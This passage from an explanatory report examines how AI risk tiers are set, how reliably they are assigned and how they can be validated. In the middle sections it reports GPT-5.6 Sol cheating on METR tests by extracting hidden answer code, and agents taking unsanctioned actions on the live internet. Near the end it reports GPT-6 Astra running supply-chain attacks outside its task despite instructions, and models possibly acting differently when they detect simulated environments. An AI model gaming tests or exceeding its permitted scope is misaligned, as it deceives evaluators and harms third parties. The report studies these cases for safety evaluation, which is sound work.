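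Developers use a similar comparison for dangerous capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they may treat a new model as safe enough if it consistently scores below one they have already judged safe to release. The comparison should be with a fixed model. If each new model only has to be close to the previous one, and each is 10 per cent more successful at a dangerous task, the tenth successor will be 2.6 times as successful as the original. Stelling and colleagues similarly warn that companies which measure their risk against competitors could all lower their standards together.

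Boundaries can also come from the scores alone. A quantile rule might put the top tenth of models in the highest tier. This guarantees that every tier has members, but it is appropriate only if the share of models that are dangerous stays constant. If every model became ten times as dangerous, the top tier would still contain only a tenth of them.

A natural-breaks method instead places boundaries at gaps in the scores, so that scores within each tier are as close together as possible. If six models score 10, 12, 14, 40, 42 and 44, the boundary falls between 14 and 40. Few models then score near the boundary, where a small measurement error could change their tier. But a gap in the scores isn't evidence of a gap in danger. It may exist only because no company released a medium-sized model that year, and several new models with scores in the twenties would remove it.

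### The cost of each mistake

If analysts can estimate the probability of harm at each score, they can derive a boundary from the losses that wrong decisions cause. Let p be the probability that a model will cause serious harm without extra safeguards. Let L_false alarm be the loss from a false alarm (adding the safeguards to a harmless model) and L_miss the loss from a miss (leaving them off a harmful one). For simplicity, assume that the safeguards work and that correct decisions cause no loss.

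The expected cost of adding the safeguards is (1 − p) × C_false alarm, and the expected cost of leaving them off is p × C_miss. Adding them is cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false alarm,

which rearranges to

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the boundary for adding safeguards is a probability of harm of 1/(1 + 19), or 5 per cent. Suppose a false alarm costs a company $10 million and a miss costs it $190 million. At a 10 per cent probability of harm, the expected cost is $9 million with safeguards and $19 million without them, so the company should add them. At 2 per cent, the figures are $9.8 million and $3.8 million, so it should leave them off.

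Weaker safeguards raise the boundary. If they would prevent only half of the $190 million loss, the comparison is between $10 million and $95 million, and the boundary becomes 9.5 per cent. The boundary also depends on who sets it, because the company bears most of the cost of a false alarm, while other people bear most of the loss from a miss. A false alarm delays sales and adds the running cost of protections. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in 2026 has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. If the company would bear only $10 million of the $190 million loss, a boundary set in its own interest would be 50 per cent.

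The cost rule doesn't require certainty that a model is dangerous, and it can require action on a fairly small chance when missing a dangerous model would be very harmful. On August 7, 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI acted on this kind of reasoning when it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. McCaslin and colleagues would have developers state which test results would rule a capability in or out. Results in between leave the question open, and the cost rule then favours treating the model as dangerous unless its probability of harm is below the boundary.

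The rule is hard to apply to the worst disasters. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the boundary is a probability of 0.1 per cent, and no current test can distinguish a 0.05 per cent chance of a novel pandemic from a 0.2 per cent chance. To use the rule, people still have to state how much worse they consider a miss than a false alarm. Analysts can use the same ratio to compare whole schemes by their net benefit.

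### Boundaries tuned to past results

A tier boundary chosen because it best fits the records of past incidents will nearly always seem to predict incidents better than it does, because the choice reflects chance features of the data as well as any real pattern.

Suppose five of ten AI systems cause incidents, and their test scores are unrelated to which ones do. A boundary fixed beforehand would classify half of the systems correctly on average. An analyst who tries every boundary and keeps the best one would get 65 per cent right on average. The same search would give 62 per cent with 20 systems and 56 per cent with 100. On new systems, each of these boundaries would be right half the time. Searching for several boundaries at once creates even more chances of a coincidental fit.

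Analysts should choose tier boundaries using one set of cases and test them on another. If there are too few cases to divide permanently, they can use cross-validation: they set aside a few cases, choose the boundaries using the rest, test them on the cases they set aside, and repeat until every case has been set aside once. They must choose the boundaries from scratch each time, because if they choose them once using all the data and cross-validate only the final scheme, the test cases have already influenced the boundaries.

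### What cutting a score throws away

If a score follows a bell curve, we can calculate how much information the tiers discard. The figures in the table, which the statistician David Cox published in 1957, are for boundaries that minimize this loss.

| Number of tiers | Variation in the score that the tiers retain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 6 | 94% |

If outcomes rise in a straight line with the score, the same shares apply to prediction. A score that explained 50 per cent of the variation in outcomes would explain only 32 per cent if it were cut into two tiers, roughly the same loss as throwing away a third of the data. Adding a third tier recovers much of that loss, but adding a sixth recovers very little.

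Safety schemes usually lose more information, because their designers place boundaries where the danger is rather than where they would preserve the most detail. A single boundary that separates the top 5 per cent of models from the rest retains only 22 per cent of the variation in scores. Scores are therefore better than tiers for forecasting incidents across all models. The lost detail may not matter to a company that only needs to know whether a model requires the strictest safeguards, provided the boundary is in the right place. A developer can serve both purposes by publishing the score next to the tier.

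### How many tiers to have

A tier is useful mainly if it changes what somebody does, so five tiers are not necessarily better than three, although the table might suggest they are. The cost rule can show how many tiers a set of responses justifies. Suppose monitoring a model's users would cost a company $10 million if the model is harmless and prevent a loss of $190 million if it is harmful. Delaying the release as well would cost a further $30 million for a harmless model and prevent a further $70 million of loss from a harmful one. The rule gives boundaries at a 5 per cent probability that the model is harmful for monitoring and 30 per cent for delay, so the three responses, including doing nothing, justify three tiers.

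Some responses don't justify their own tier. Suppose monitoring costs $10 million and prevents $10 million of loss, while delaying the release costs a further $10 million and prevents a further $90 million. Monitoring alone would never be the cheapest choice. The company should do nothing until the probability of the loss reaches 20 per cent, and then delay the release. A middle tier for monitoring would only postpone that delay.

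In April 2025, OpenAI reduced the four levels in its 2023 scheme (Low, Medium, High and Critical) to High and Critical. It wrote in the change log that the lower levels "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had said it would not release a model above medium risk. It could therefore release a model at either Low or Medium, so the boundary between them did not affect that decision. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the two remaining levels as thresholds tied to specific commitments.

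*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues for the four old levels because they gave outsiders a scale for discussing how dangerous a model was before it reached High. It concedes that the levels could be called non-functional, since every model would be at least Low and any decent one at least Medium by then. Losing that scale hurts public debate, but OpenAI could make up for it by publishing comparable scores, without restoring the old levels.

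Fortune reports that under the same revision, OpenAI would consider releasing High models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old scheme also rated models after mitigation, so good enough safeguards could already bring a dangerous model down to Medium. OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safeguards, while keeping the boundaries the same, if a rival released a similarly capable model without comparable protections. It must first establish that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

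OpenAI announced another rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, but it was still using the Critical level when it classified Astra that September. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It includes manipulation even though OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, on the grounds that persuasion didn't meet the criteria for severe harm.

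### Tiers that serve as warnings

A tier that adds no safeguards can still be worth having if it gives people time to prepare. OpenAI's High level for AI research partly serves this purpose. It requires tighter security, but OpenAI also describes it as a milestone by which the company should have made significant progress on the much larger investments needed for the Critical level.

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, uses two boundaries to create three zones. The red line marks an intolerable risk, and the yellow line below it gives early warning that a model is approaching one. Developers may deploy a model in the green zone routinely, with continued monitoring. In the yellow zone, they must strengthen its safeguards and control its deployment. In the red zone, they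 must suspend development, deployment or both. Unlike OpenAI's Medium level, the yellow zone has its own response.

A technical report accompanying the framework applied the yellow and red lines to models available in mid-2025. None crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, but none reached it for cyber offence. With only a red line, these two types of risk would have received the same rating.

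A warning tier should be wide enough that developers can finish the next set of safeguards before models pass through it. If models' scores rise by 5 points a month and those safeguards take six months to build, the yellow line should be at least 30 points below the red one.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice turns several of these choices into commitments. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the AI Act identifies partly by the computing power used to train them. Under Commitment 4, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, signatories must specify criteria for accepting systemic risks, determine whether a model's risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to develop, release or use the model.

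The criteria must include measurable risk tiers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must define the tiers in advance and base them on model capabilities. The artificialintelligenceact.eu summary also lists risk estimates and a model's behavioural tendencies as possible measures. Signatories must apply the tiers with a safety margin to allow for abilities that emerge after testing, tests that understate a model's abilities, and safeguards that people circumvent.

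Signatories must include at least one tier that their models haven't yet reached. They must also estimate when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far, and explain the assumptions behind the estimate. Without these requirements, a company could put all its models in its top tier and have no plan for anything more dangerous.

METR's eight-hour cyber tier is an attempt to meet these requirements. Before developing a model in this tier, a company would need security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company would have to verify the identity of customers who wanted to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR acknowledges that its example gives no way to measure some of the other tiers.

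The Code leaves the hardest choice, how much risk is acceptable, to the companies. A tier can be measurable, set in advance and not yet reached, but still begin well above the point where serious harm becomes likely.

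## Whether the same model gets the same tier twice

Two evaluators who test the same model should put it in the same tier. If they often disagree, the tiers can't predict much. Suppose two tiers are the same size. Each year, 2 per cent of the systems that belong in the lower tier cause an incident, compared with 20 per cent of those that belong in the upper tier. If evaluators put a random 16 per cent of each group in the wrong tier, the observed rates become about 5 and 17 per cent. If they misplace a random half of each group, both tiers have a rate of 11 per cent, and a system's tier no longer helps predict whether it will cause an incident.

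Evaluators may disagree about a model's tier because of chance, because they ran or scored the test differently, or because they interpreted the rules differently. Adding tasks reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't settle how to score a test or what a rule means.

### Luck near a boundary

A model that succeeds at 55 per cent of a certain kind of task won't succeed at exactly 55 tasks in every test of 100. If the tasks are independent, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points. A tier boundary at 50 per cent is therefore one standard deviation below the model's true rate, and using a normal approximation, the model has a 16 per cent chance of scoring below it. Two such tests would put the model in different tiers 27 per cent of the time.

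The bell curve only approximates this chance. The exact chance is 13 per cent for fewer than 50 successes and 18 per cent for 50 or fewer, so a scheme should state which tier a score of exactly 50 belongs to. The table gives the approximate chance of scoring below the boundary for other true success rates and test lengths.

| True success rate | 25 tasks | 100 tasks | 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
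| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 46% | 42% | 34% |
| 55% | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 60% | 15% | 2% | Below 0.1% |

A longer test doesn't make a model more likely to get the same tier twice if its true rate is exactly on the boundary. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves a similar result for manufacturing, where buyers approve a production process if an index of its consistency reaches a fixed value, often 1.33. Buyers typically estimate the index from 20 to 50 measurements. If the true index equals the threshold, the chance of approval approaches one half as the number of measurements grows.

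The range of true rates for which the tier decision is doubtful shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. For a model with a true rate of 51 per cent, reducing the chance of misplacement to 5 per cent would take nearly 7,000 tasks.

These figures are optimistic if the tasks resemble one another. Suppose the 100 tasks are 20 groups of five, and a model that can do one task in a group can do them all. The test then provides only as much information as 20 independent tasks, and the chance of misplacing the 55 per cent model rises from 16 to about 33 per cent. Running the same tasks again reduces the error from chance variation between attempts, but not the error from which tasks happen to be in the test. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report the uncertainty in a score and the number of runs behind it.

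The uncertainty in real tests can be large. METR estimated the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A tier boundary at either two or five hours would fall inside that range. Estimates are even less certain for the most capable models, because only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

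### One test, three scores

In June 2026, METR published three very different time horizons for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The model had cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

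| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A scheme with boundaries at 40 and 160 hours, roughly a working week and a working month, would put Sol in a different tier under each method. The range around the standard estimate covers chance variation in the test results but not the choice of scoring rule, and both of the other estimates lie outside it.

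None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the attempts removes the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes credits the model with software work it didn't do, although finding a way into hidden files is some evidence of hacking skill. A scheme could therefore reasonably count the same behaviour as a failure in a test of research ability and as a warning sign in cybersecurity, if its designers decide this in advance.

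METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This suggests that a tier can be more stable than the score behind it if the model is far from the boundary. But outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion, because it depends partly on OpenAI's scores.

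The tools and instructions that testers give a model can also change its score. METR thinks the wording of its own prompts and tasks may affect how often models cheat. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment on customer-service tasks in which AI agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. A change of that size could move a model from 55 to 46 per cent, below a boundary at 50, no matter how many tasks the test contained. McCaslin and colleagues note that when a model does badly, a report may not make clear whether the model lacked the ability, the testers failed to bring it out, or safeguards blocked it.

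### People applying the same law

Under the EU's AI Act, people classify systems from a written description, without a test score. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) studied how 78 employees of one large industrial company did this with a web tool that turned the Act into a series of questions. Researchers watched 11 of them classify real systems, and the other 67 used the tool alone.

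Twenty-one of those 67 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question of whether other EU product laws covered their system and required an outside body to assess it. Answering it can require knowing the details of 20 laws. Participants also struggled with the term "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk and which the Act defines differently from EU machinery law. When the tool asked about prohibited practices, several observed participants thought about how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, and often misclassified it as a result. Only half of the observed group said they felt confident using the tool alone.

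Participants mostly classified different systems, so these results show where two people might disagree but not how often they would. The tool's explanations and examples were the most popular forms of help, which suggests some of the disagreement is avoidable. Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, had already found that a decision tree helped people without legal training classify systems faster and more accurately under an earlier draft of the Act. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines with examples of high-risk systems, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

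Specialists have also found many systems hard to place. In *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, tried to classify 106 business systems under drafts of the Act. It rated 19 as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited, but couldn't decide on the other 42. The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. The difficulty varied by field, with nine of the ten human resources systems clearly high-risk and seven of the ten accounting and finance systems unclear.

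The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, which holds these classifications, acknowledges that missing details about some systems were part of the problem. For other systems, more detail would not have helped, because appliedAI couldn't tell what the draft law meant by terms such as "safety component" or "task allocation".

The appliedAI Institute's later study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, applies the final Act to 628 German start-ups and leaves only 69 unclassified. It rates 142 as high-risk, so the high-risk share is between 23 and 34 per cent, depending on how many of the unclassified start-ups belong in that tier. Five language models voted on the risk tier for each use of AI, and human experts then reviewed the result. The study reports that the models' labels matched the final ones 89.6 per cent of the time, but this doesn't measure independent agreement, because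 the reviewers saw the models' answers before giving their own.

### Measuring agreement

In a proper check of repeatability, at least two people classify the same systems without seeing each other's answers. The table gives invented results for 100 systems.

| | Rater B: low | Rater B: middle | Rater B: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: low** | 40 | 8 | 0 | 48 |
| **Rater A: middle** | 7 | 12 | 9 | 28 |
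| **Rater A: high** | 0 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| **Total** | 47 | 26 | 27 | 100 |

The raters agree on 40 + 12 + 18 systems, or 70 per cent. Some of that agreement would occur even if they assigned tiers at random, as long as each used the tiers as often as in the table. Both would say "low" for 0.48 × 0.47 of the systems, "middle" for 0.28 × 0.26 and "high" for 0.24 × 0.27, which adds up to 36 per cent. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the raters achieve:

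kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.70 − 0.363) ÷ (1 − 0.363), or 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

This version of kappa treats all disagreements equally, so confusing low with high counts no more than confusing low with middle. Caban considers it the wrong choice for ordered categories. A weighted kappa that counts a disagreement between neighbouring tiers as half a disagreement gives 0.66 for the same table, because these raters never confuse low with high.

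Neither version shows which tier causes the most disagreement. To find out, analysts can divide the number of matching ratings in each tier by the total number of times the raters used that tier. The two raters used "middle" 28 + 26 = 54 times, and 24 of those ratings matched (two for each of the 12 systems both raters put there), so agreement is 0.44. When one rater chose the middle tier, the other chose a different tier more often than not. The same calculation gives 0.84 for low and 0.71 for high.

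Raters have a harder time agreeing on a middle tier because it has two boundaries, while an end tier has only one. But a developer whose system is rated "middle" still has to follow that tier's rules, and in this example a second opinion would probably change which rules apply. Low agreement is also an early sign that two tiers may overlap. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reports that language models have similar difficulty separating the Act's limited and minimal risks.

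Looking at each tier separately is especially important when dangerous systems are rare. For example, two raters might sort 100 systems into a low and a high tier, agreeing that 94 are low and one is high. Of the other five, one rater calls three high and the other rater calls the remaining two high. They agree on 95 per cent of the systems, yet kappa is only 0.26 and agreement on the high tier is 0.29. A company could truthfully report 95 per cent agreement even though its raters rarely agree on which systems are dangerous.

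How much agreement is enough depends on how the rating will be used. Researchers often call a kappa above 0.61 "substantial", but Caban objects that this label comes from behavioural science and has no special authority for AI. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.70 on a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 where the scores are used to decide deployment or legal compliance. Alpha and kappa are only roughly comparable, but the raters in the first table would probably miss both minimums. In Caban's survey of 55 papers on testing AI agents, 26 gave no measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

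Training helps, but raters can still differ. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) had four AI specialists sort 87 requirements in the AI Act by whether they concerned AI risks, company processes or documentation. The specialists first practised on 21 of the requirements and revised their instructions until they agreed well. On the full set, agreement was 0.69 on a version of kappa for several raters, but kappa for individual pairs ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. These figures may not carry over to risk tiers, because the specialists were sorting legal requirements rather than AI systems. Still, the spread between pairs shows that a scheme tested with only one pair of raters could look much more or less reliable than it is.

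Raters, like a panel that sets a boundary between tiers, can agree perfectly and still be wrong, for example if they all rely on the same misleading description of a system.

### When the evidence doesn't settle the tier

Developers sometimes have to choose a tier before they know which one is right, and OpenAI has repeatedly chosen the higher one. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It took the same approach to GPT-5 the following month. In August 2026 it was similarly cautious about Astra when it could not yet rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity.

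Astra's case supports acting early, since the suspicion proved correct within a month. But one case can't show how often such suspicions are correct, and a developer that already has the stricter safeguards in place has little reason to pay for the tests that would confirm or rule out its suspicion.

The default tier for unclear cases can matter as much as the evidence. appliedAI expected companies to treat unclear systems as high-risk to be safe, but reported that most of these systems seemed likely to fall into the lower class, based on discussions with European institutions. In the later start-up study, a tied vote between the language models went to the lower tier. Two evaluators with the same evidence will disagree about every doubtful case if one defaults to the higher tier and the other to the lower.

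A scheme can reduce the risk of placing a model too low by requiring a score well below the boundary for the lower tier. In the example of 100 tasks and a boundary at 50 per cent, evaluators could assign the lower tier only to models that score below 40, which is about two standard deviations below the boundary. The chance of placing the 55 per cent model too low would fall from 16 to about 0.1 per cent. But a model with a true rate of 45 per cent, which belongs in the lower tier, would be placed in the upper tier 84 per cent of the time instead of 16. Some manufacturers use a comparable rule and approve a process only if the low end of the estimated range for its quality is above the threshold.

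Caution also changes what a tier means. Suppose 10 models are definitely High, and each has a 20 per cent chance of causing serious harm without extra safeguards. Another 30 are only suspected of being High. A third of these are High, with the same 20 per cent chance, and the rest have a 2 per cent chance. The average for a suspected model is therefore 8 per cent. That is above the 5 per cent boundary from the earlier cost example, so a developer facing those costs would be right to protect all 40.

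But the average risk across the 40 models is 11 per cent, barely half the risk of a model that is definitely High. Anyone who judged High models by the tier's record would underestimate the most dangerous ones. If the developer kept adding suspected models and most turned out to be harmless, people might start to ignore High ratings as false alarms.

The developer can avoid most of this by giving suspected models the same safeguards as confirmed ones but labelling the two groups separately, for example as "High, established" and "High, not ruled out". Analysts could then check each group against outcomes. Anthropic made a similar distinction in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 protections but said it had not determined whether the model needed them.

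A separate label could give a company an excuse to relax its safeguards for models that are "only suspected", so the scheme should require the same safeguards for both groups. It should also set a date for retesting the suspected models and specify what result would move them out of the tier.

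## What to check tiers against when serious harm is rare

Even when evaluators assign tiers consistently, researchers still need to check the tiers against outcomes. Some schemes have plenty of outcomes to use. If a chatbot labels its answers by confidence, for example, researchers can check the labels against thousands of answers they know to be right or wrong. But the highest tiers for AI models are meant to prevent disasters on a scale that no model is known to have caused.

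### How little a clean record proves

Suppose 20 models have been in use for a year without a catastrophe. If each model independently had a probability p of causing one, the chance of seeing no catastrophes would be (1 − p)^20. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), which is about 0.139. The record is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a catastrophe rate of up to about 14 per cent per model.

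Related models provide even less evidence. Successive versions of a model often share training data, weaknesses and safeguards, so if one is safe, the others probably are too. The right-hand column of the table shows the extreme case, where models come in groups of four that are either all safe or all dangerous.

| Models with no catastrophe | Highest compatible rate if independent | Highest compatible rate in groups of four |
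|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 45% |
| 100 | 3% | 11% |
| 300 | 1% | 4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Comparing the risk of two tiers is harder than putting an upper limit on the risk of one. Suppose ten models in a lower tier each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and ten in an upper tier each have a 5 per cent chance. The chance that neither tier has a catastrophe that year is 0.999^10 × 0.95^10, or 59 per cent, so the two tiers would most likely have identical records even though each model in the upper tier is 50 times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

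Developers face the same difficulty with milder failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Anyone validating a tier has to check it against an outcome more common than catastrophe, and then argue that the two are connected.

### Recorded incidents

Real incidents are the closest substitute, because someone was harmed or nearly harmed. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. Later that year, a state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. With enough cases like these, analysts could check whether models in higher cyber tiers cause more break-ins. To validate the top tier, they would also have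 to assume that the models behind many ordinary crimes are the most likely to cause a disaster.

Anthropic's investigators uncovered both cases. A company that looks harder for misuse will find more of it, and a developer that lets people download its model may never learn what they do with it. The number of recorded incidents therefore depends on how much misuse is detected as well as how much harm occurs.

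Official statistics often don't record which AI model, if any, attackers used. For example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. Totals like these can still show whether attacks are becoming more serious.

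Databases of AI incidents name the model, but they mix very different events. The OECD's monitor, which draws on news articles, has two entries for the same model. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) covers the release itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Raises Concerns Over Academic Integrity and Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) covers both the model's hacking abilities and complaints that it cited too little earlier mathematics. Counting entries per model would partly measure press coverage.

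Analysts also need to know how many opportunities there were for an incident. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had that figure for an incident in its own tests in July 2026. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs (8 per cent) an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet, Cyber Daily reported. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, but comparing the models' rates would also require knowing how many runs each had. AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes. Near misses like this are more common than disasters and so easier to count, but a scheme that predicts near misses may not predict disasters.

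### Simulated attacks

A simulation lets evaluators observe a dangerous act many times without hurting anyone. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into through a long series of steps. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI moved towards them partly because capture-the-flag exercises were unrealistic and rarely included monitoring by defenders.

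In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, which has strong security controls and no planted route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. OpenAI had already rated Astra, but not Sol, Critical. These later results from an outside body are what one would expect if that boundary were in the right place.

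This is better evidence than most tier boundaries have, but it comes from very few models. With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95 per cent confident that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on this network at least 78 per cent of the time. More runs would make that estimate more precise, but they wouldn't add another model on either side of the boundary. The two Astra models are also closely related. Someone choosing at random whether to rate Astra or Sol as Critical would have had an even chance of picking the one that solved the range.

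The simulation was also easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was responding to the intrusion, and a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from the start. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The results support the claim that Astra is more capable than Sol more strongly than they support any estimate of the harm Astra would cause.

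Realistic simulations are expensive, so evaluators have few of them. For this reason, AISI in July 2026 treated comparisons between models on its ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons on its larger set of narrow tasks. Success rates on a range also stop distinguishing between models once they all solve it. Those on Zero Energy no longer separate the two Astra models, although GPT-6.2 took a median of 15 hours and GPT-6 took 43.

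Other simulations test what a model does without being asked. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack, which spreads malicious code through software that other people use, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. The targets were outside the scope of its task. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

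These rates are more relevant to a tier for loss of control than to OpenAI's cyber levels, which describe what a model can do. They also reflect both inclination and ability, since a model inclined to attack but without the skill would score zero. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that a model may behave differently if it detects that its environment is simulated.

### Trials with people

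Biology tiers often depend on how much a model helps a novice, which researchers can measure directly in a controlled trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

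The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

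The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

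Other measures suggest the models helped a little. In the AI group, 69 per cent completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55 per cent of the others, although chance could plausibly explain the difference (P = 0.059). A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, and the interval includes both a moderate reduction and a large increase in the chance of success.

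The trial was the right kind of experiment to test a biology tier, but it was too small to confirm or refute one. Participants had Claude Opus 4 throughout and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The developers of both models had adopted stricter biological safeguards without establishing that the models needed them. OpenAI's High level is based on "meaningful" help for novices, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much help is meaningful. If it means tripling novices' success rate, the trial is evidence that these models didn't provide it. If doubling the rate is enough, the trial leaves the question open.

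The study was too small because the tasks proved harder than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but the actual rate without AI was 6.6 per cent. At that rate, the study had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate to 12.3 per cent. A standard approximation suggests that a 90 per cent chance of detecting it would take about 440 people in each group.

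Validating a boundary between two tiers would take even more people, because the trial would have to compare a model just below the boundary with one just above it. Suppose 8 per cent of novices succeed with the first model and 12 per cent with the second. Detecting that difference with the same reliability would take about 960 people in each group. Researchers could recruit fewer people by choosing easier tasks or measuring how far each participant gets, but they would have to show that partial progress predicts success.

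The trial also casts doubt on using written tests to set biology tiers. Leading models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, yet they made little difference to novices' lab work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise wrong answers. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, so the trial may underestimate what more skilled users could achieve. It also provides little evidence about later models, since developers had released new ones by the time the results appeared, six months after the last session.

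### Expert forecasts

Experts can estimate the probability of events that have never happened, so forecasts are available even for the highest tiers. But such forecasts can be badly wrong even on much easier questions. In a companion survey to the biology trial, specialists and forecasters with strong records predicted that 12 per cent of novices would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. In the trial, AI made no detectable difference.

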